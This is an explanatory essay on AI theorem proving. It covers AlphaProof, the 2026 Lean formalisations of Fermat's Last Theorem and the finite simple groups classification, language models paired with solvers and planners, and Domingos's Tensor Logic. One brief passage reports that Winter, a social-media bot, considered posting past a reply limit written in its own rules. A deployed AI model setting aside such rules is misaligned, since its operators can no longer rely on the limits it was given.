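AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024, uses Lean for training as well as for checking. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable reward, and the kernel provides one. The program learned roughly as follows:

1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025).
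2. For each statement, a network tried to find either a proof or a disproof by choosing one tactic after another. Lean carried out each tactic and returned whatever remained to be proved.
3. When Lean accepted a complete proof, the program added it to the training data. The network learned to prefer tactics that had worked, and to estimate how far an unfinished proof was from the end.
4. The improved network went back to the statements it had not yet settled.

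The search resembles that of a chess program. *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on an explanation by the DeepMind researcher Julian Schrittwieser, describes a tree in which each position is a partly finished proof and each move is a tactic. Unlike a move in a game, a tactic can split one task into several that must all succeed. For example, to prove that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every n, the tactic "induction" creates two tasks, to prove the formula for n = 0 and to prove that it holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n. The program therefore scores such a position by the harder of the two.

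Many of the 80 million translations must have been wrong, but this did little harm. A mistranslated problem is usually still a definite statement, which AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving. Mistakes in Cyc are more serious because Cyc uses its formulas as premises, while AlphaProof did not assume that the translated statements were true.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range, one point below gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on them before it found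 a proof.

This is close to the design that defenders of a logical core have in mind, because every position in the search is formal and the network only suggests moves. But suggesting good moves took an olympiad-strength network, and within a year general language models were reaching gold-medal level with proofs written in ordinary prose.

### Where the ideas came from in 2026

In 2026 AI systems moved from contest problems to research. In February OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research problems without a proof checker. The company thought at least five of the ten proofs were likely correct, but acknowledged that this was hard to establish without experts. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI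 announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as "a straightforward query to a chatbot".

Formal proof became much cheaper in the summer. Three large projects published in September and October show what it contributed.

| Result | Effort | Source of the main ideas | Role of formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic, 4 September) | 11 days, dozens of agents, 13 million lines | Andrew Wiles and other mathematicians | checked the proof |
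| Local smoothing (OpenAI, 26 October) | translated into Lean within a day | a language model | checked the proof afterwards |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom Math, 26 October) | 24 days, dozens of agents, 43.1 million lines | about 100 mathematicians, apart from one new repair | checked the proof and helped expose a gap |

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. It relied on a great deal of earlier work, much of which nobody had put into a formal language. Anthropic set a team of agents to translate a simplified version of the argument into Lean. The agents ran on a general-purpose language model and used about six billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), or about 200,000 for each of the 29,511 theorems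 in the finished proof.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of the Lean, which stated the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities. The finished proof relies on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent checkers supported the result, and one of them compared the statement of the theorem with the usual one.

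The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform built by a group at Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's main idea as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The platform records which statements depend on which, so an agent can pick a missing piece without remembering the whole argument. Short searches between lemmas avoid much of the combinatorial explosion. In this project, language models wrote thousands of the lemmas, following a published proof.

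Excerpts from the agents' written reasoning look very different from a resolution proof. On the third day, one agent told another that its method relied on a false claim. The second agent checked the objection, accepted it and dropped the method, but noted that the statement it was trying to prove might still be true. On the fifth day, an agent tried to recall why the prime number 5 needs special treatment in one step, wrote down several half-remembered references, and then reconstructed the reason. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Anthropic chose the excerpts largely with Claude's help, and written reasoning may not fully reflect what happens inside the network. Still, the excerpts illustrate Demski's point about guessing in mathematics.

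So the main ideas were human, the language models supplied many smaller ones, and logic checked them all. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. He thought we learn a great deal from it about what formalisation can now do. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic had cut the time from 11 days to 30 hours by 9 November.

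OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture contained new mathematics. The conjecture, from 1991, holds that waves can focus very sharply only briefly. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, using a newly constructed differential equation. The company obtained the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. The idea therefore came from a network working in ordinary mathematical language, and Lean confirmed the proof afterwards. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data", which mathematicians still have to turn into understanding.

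Another result in the same release concerns the speed of deduction. Computer scientists had widely accepted the exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, there is some fixed δ > 0 such that no method can solve every SAT problem with n letters and at most three alternatives per clause in about 2^(δn) steps. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model disproved this on 16 October and that the company had the proof in Lean a day later. So for every δ, however small, some method stays within that limit on large enough problems. With δ = 0.01 and a thousand letters, 2^(δn) is only about a thousand. The actual number of steps also includes a constant factor, which may be astronomically large, and nobody has yet turned the proof into a faster solver. The result doesn't settle whether SAT has a polynomial-time method, but it does undercut any argument that assumes propositional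 deduction must take fully exponential time in the worst case.

Axiom Math's project went furthest in using formal logic to find mistakes. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof of the classification at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, and 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that they divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

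The translation turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. In the most serious, a 1986 argument relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom and the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon repaired the argument using a new theorem and a theory that Solomon had published in 1976. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the kernel checked every logical step of the finished proof. Writing a proof in a formal language can thus lead people to new mathematics by exposing missing steps, though the language does not supply those steps.

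Finding results and checking them overlap somewhat. Anthropic reports that writing Lean also seems to help Claude prove new results, because partial formal proofs let it test a guess before building on it. Most discoveries evidently don't depend on this, though. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, almost all from one prompt to a single agent, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Only about a third came with formal proofs.

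Defenders of a logical core proposed a large body of formulas and inference, guided by a small trained part. These projects instead use an enormous trained network for nearly all the reasoning, and the indispensable logical part is a kernel of several thousand lines of code.

### Language models with and without a solver

Puzzles allow a fairer measure of how much a logic engine adds than mathematical research does, since nobody runs the same discovery twice, with and without one. In a typical puzzle, five people live in a row of houses, and clues such as "the tea drinker lives next to the owner of the cat" determine who lives where. In 2025 Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues tested language models on ZebraLogic, a set of a thousand such puzzles. GPT-4o solved about 32% of them, while o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 81%. Ordinary models like GPT-4o did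 badly as the puzzles grew.

The same year, Pascal Kesseli, Peter O'Hearn and Ricardo Silveira Cabral of Meta had a language model translate the clues of these puzzles into a formal language called Logic.py. A constraint solver then found the answers. With this method, the success rate of Llama 3.1 70B, a model without long reasoning, rose by 65 percentage points to more than 90%. The solver needs the translation because it cannot process English, but given correct formulas, it solves puzzles of this size almost instantly.

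Planning problems are already written in a formal language, so a solver can work on them directly. In a study published in 2025, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues gave an early version of o1 problems about stacking blocks. It solved 97.8% of them, but only 52.8% when the researchers replaced the familiar words with misleading ones and left the problems otherwise unchanged. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in both sets, usually in a fraction of a second. Wording affected o1 much as it affects people in Wason's card task, who respond differently when the cards are about beer drinkers instead of vowels, while the planner uses only the form of the problem.

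Language models have narrowed the gap with conventional planners. In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many competition problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner, when the problems used meaningful names. Disguising the names still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than in earlier studies of other models. GPT-5 and those earlier models are now well behind the leading ones, so their scores don't show what a model can do on its own in late 2026.

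Solvers will probably keep their advantage longest on large, exact problems. For the Ramsey proof, it makes more sense for a language model to run a SAT solver than to work through the proof itself. For everyday problems, most of the difficulty lies in translating the problem into logic. If the model misreads a clue, the solver will give a valid answer to the wrong puzzle.

### A part of the mind or a tool

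Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs both neural networks and symbolic reasoning. *An AI Called Winter* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) summarises the argument in his book *Kluge* that the human mind is a collection of imperfect, evolved mechanisms. Some produce quick, plausible responses, as a language model does, while slower ones reason with symbols, more like a logic program. Each kind can make up for the other's weaknesses, so a good design would contain both. In 2025 Marcus cited language models' gains from running computer code as support for this view, since code is symbolic.

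The obvious reply is that a model uses a solver as a tool, and the solver is no more the core of the model than a calculator is the core of an accountant's mind. The network controls when to call the solver, what input to send and how to use the output, and it still works without the solver. Lean's kernel, by contrast, produces nothing unless a person or a network writes proofs for it to check.

Lemmer-Webber's own example shows that it can be hard to tell whether a logical component matters. Winter is a bot that runs on a language model and posts on social media. It writes facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic-programming language, and runs them before posting. One rule limits the number of replies it may leave in a conversation. Once, Winter had written three of the four replies allowed, but it reconsidered posting another anyway. Lemmer-Webber asks whether the logic had any effect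 there or was merely a ritual. In other cases, Datalog queries found shared interests among the bot's contacts that it would otherwise have missed. The bot's own account of its behaviour is weak evidence. Someone would have to run it with and without the rules to find out whether they affect what it does.

Whether a proof checker is called a tool or a part of the system matters less than what depends on it. If a program can announce a theorem only after Lean accepts the proof, its theorems are more trustworthy, even if a neural network produced every idea in the proofs. Checking proofs is a much smaller role than McCarthy wanted for logic, and it works only where someone can state exactly what the program has to prove.

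Pedro Domingos proposed a closer union in 2025. His language, Tensor Logic, rests on the observation that applying a logical rule is nearly the same operation as multiplying tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Take the rule that if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. Write the known facts as a table M, with M[x, y] = 1 if x is in y and 0 otherwise. The rule then becomes

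M′[x, z] = step(Σ_y M[x, y] · M[y, z]),

where "step" turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 alone. Suppose a mug is in a cupboard and the cupboard is in the kitchen. For x = mug and z = kitchen, the sum contains the term 1 · 1 from y = cupboard, so M′[mug, kitchen] = 1. The program has deduced that the mug is in the kitchen.

If the entries can be any numbers and a smoother function replaces the step, the same equation describes a layer of a neural network, which gradient descent can train. Domingos also gives similar objects similar lists of numbers, so that a conclusion about mugs can carry over to cups. A setting he calls temperature controls how freely this happens, from strict deduction only at zero to reasoning by analogy at higher settings.

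Tensor Logic removes the need to connect two separate programs, and it makes the old choice between logic and networks look partly like a choice of notation. But a language model written in Tensor Logic would still have inscrutable weights. Domingos showed how to write many kinds of AI system in the language but did not train a large one, so nobody knows whether the language's strict and analogical reasoning would work well together on a knowledge base the size of Cyc's.

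### The Sylow test

In 2013 a writer with a background in pure mathematics said on the forum LessWrong that he doubted there had been meaningful progress towards general AI. He thought computer programs could not prove any theorem that required an idea. He would take it as strong evidence of progress if a program could find proofs of the Sylow theorems, which are a standard part of university algebra. The first of these theorems implies that if a group has pᵏ · m members, where p is a prime that does not divide m, then it contains a subgroup with pᵏ members.

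The cube's 24 rotations show why he chose it. Since 24 = 2³ · 3, there should be a group of eight among them. One well-known proof starts by counting the ways to pick eight of the 24 rotations. There are 735,471, an odd number. If every rotation in a set is followed by the same fixed rotation, the result is also a set of eight, so the sets fall into families whose members can be turned into one another this way. Because the total is odd, at least one family contains an odd number of sets. By a basic theorem, the size of a family times the number of rotations that leave one of its sets unchanged is 24. If the family's size is odd, the number of those rotations must be a multiple of 8. It can't exceed 8, because each of them sends a chosen rotation in the set to a different one of the set's eight rotations. So exactly eight rotations leave the set unchanged, and they form a group. Every step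 is easy to check, but nothing in the theorem suggests counting sets of eight.

Taken literally, the test is now too easy, because proofs of Sylow's theorems are in many textbooks and a language model that writes one out may only be repeating it. The writer wanted to see a program come up with an idea like the ones in those proofs, and the unit distance and local smoothing results easily meet that standard. Axiom's agents formalised a theorem that rests on the whole of the theory that Sylow's theorems introduce.

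In a 2013 reply, one participant complained that theorem provers had no "sense of direction" and suggested using probabilities to choose the most promising branch of a search. The writer doubted that anyone could make this fast enough for difficult theorems. Eleven years later, AlphaProof did something similar, using a trained network's estimates instead of explicit probability calculations. Another participant expected capturing mathematicians' ingenuity to be one of the last steps before human-level AI.

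The test assumed that only a fairly general intelligence could find ingenious proofs. AlphaProof counts against this, since it could solve olympiad problems but do nothing outside mathematics. But the model behind the Fermat proof was general-purpose, so mathematical ability is better evidence of general progress than AlphaProof alone would suggest. That progress came from a different approach than the logical tradition's. Proving theorems also cannot test whether a machine can apply its reasoning to the physical world. One of the commenters had warned that a machine might reason about mathematics as well as any person and still have trouble doing this, since it would first have to work out which part of the world was itself.
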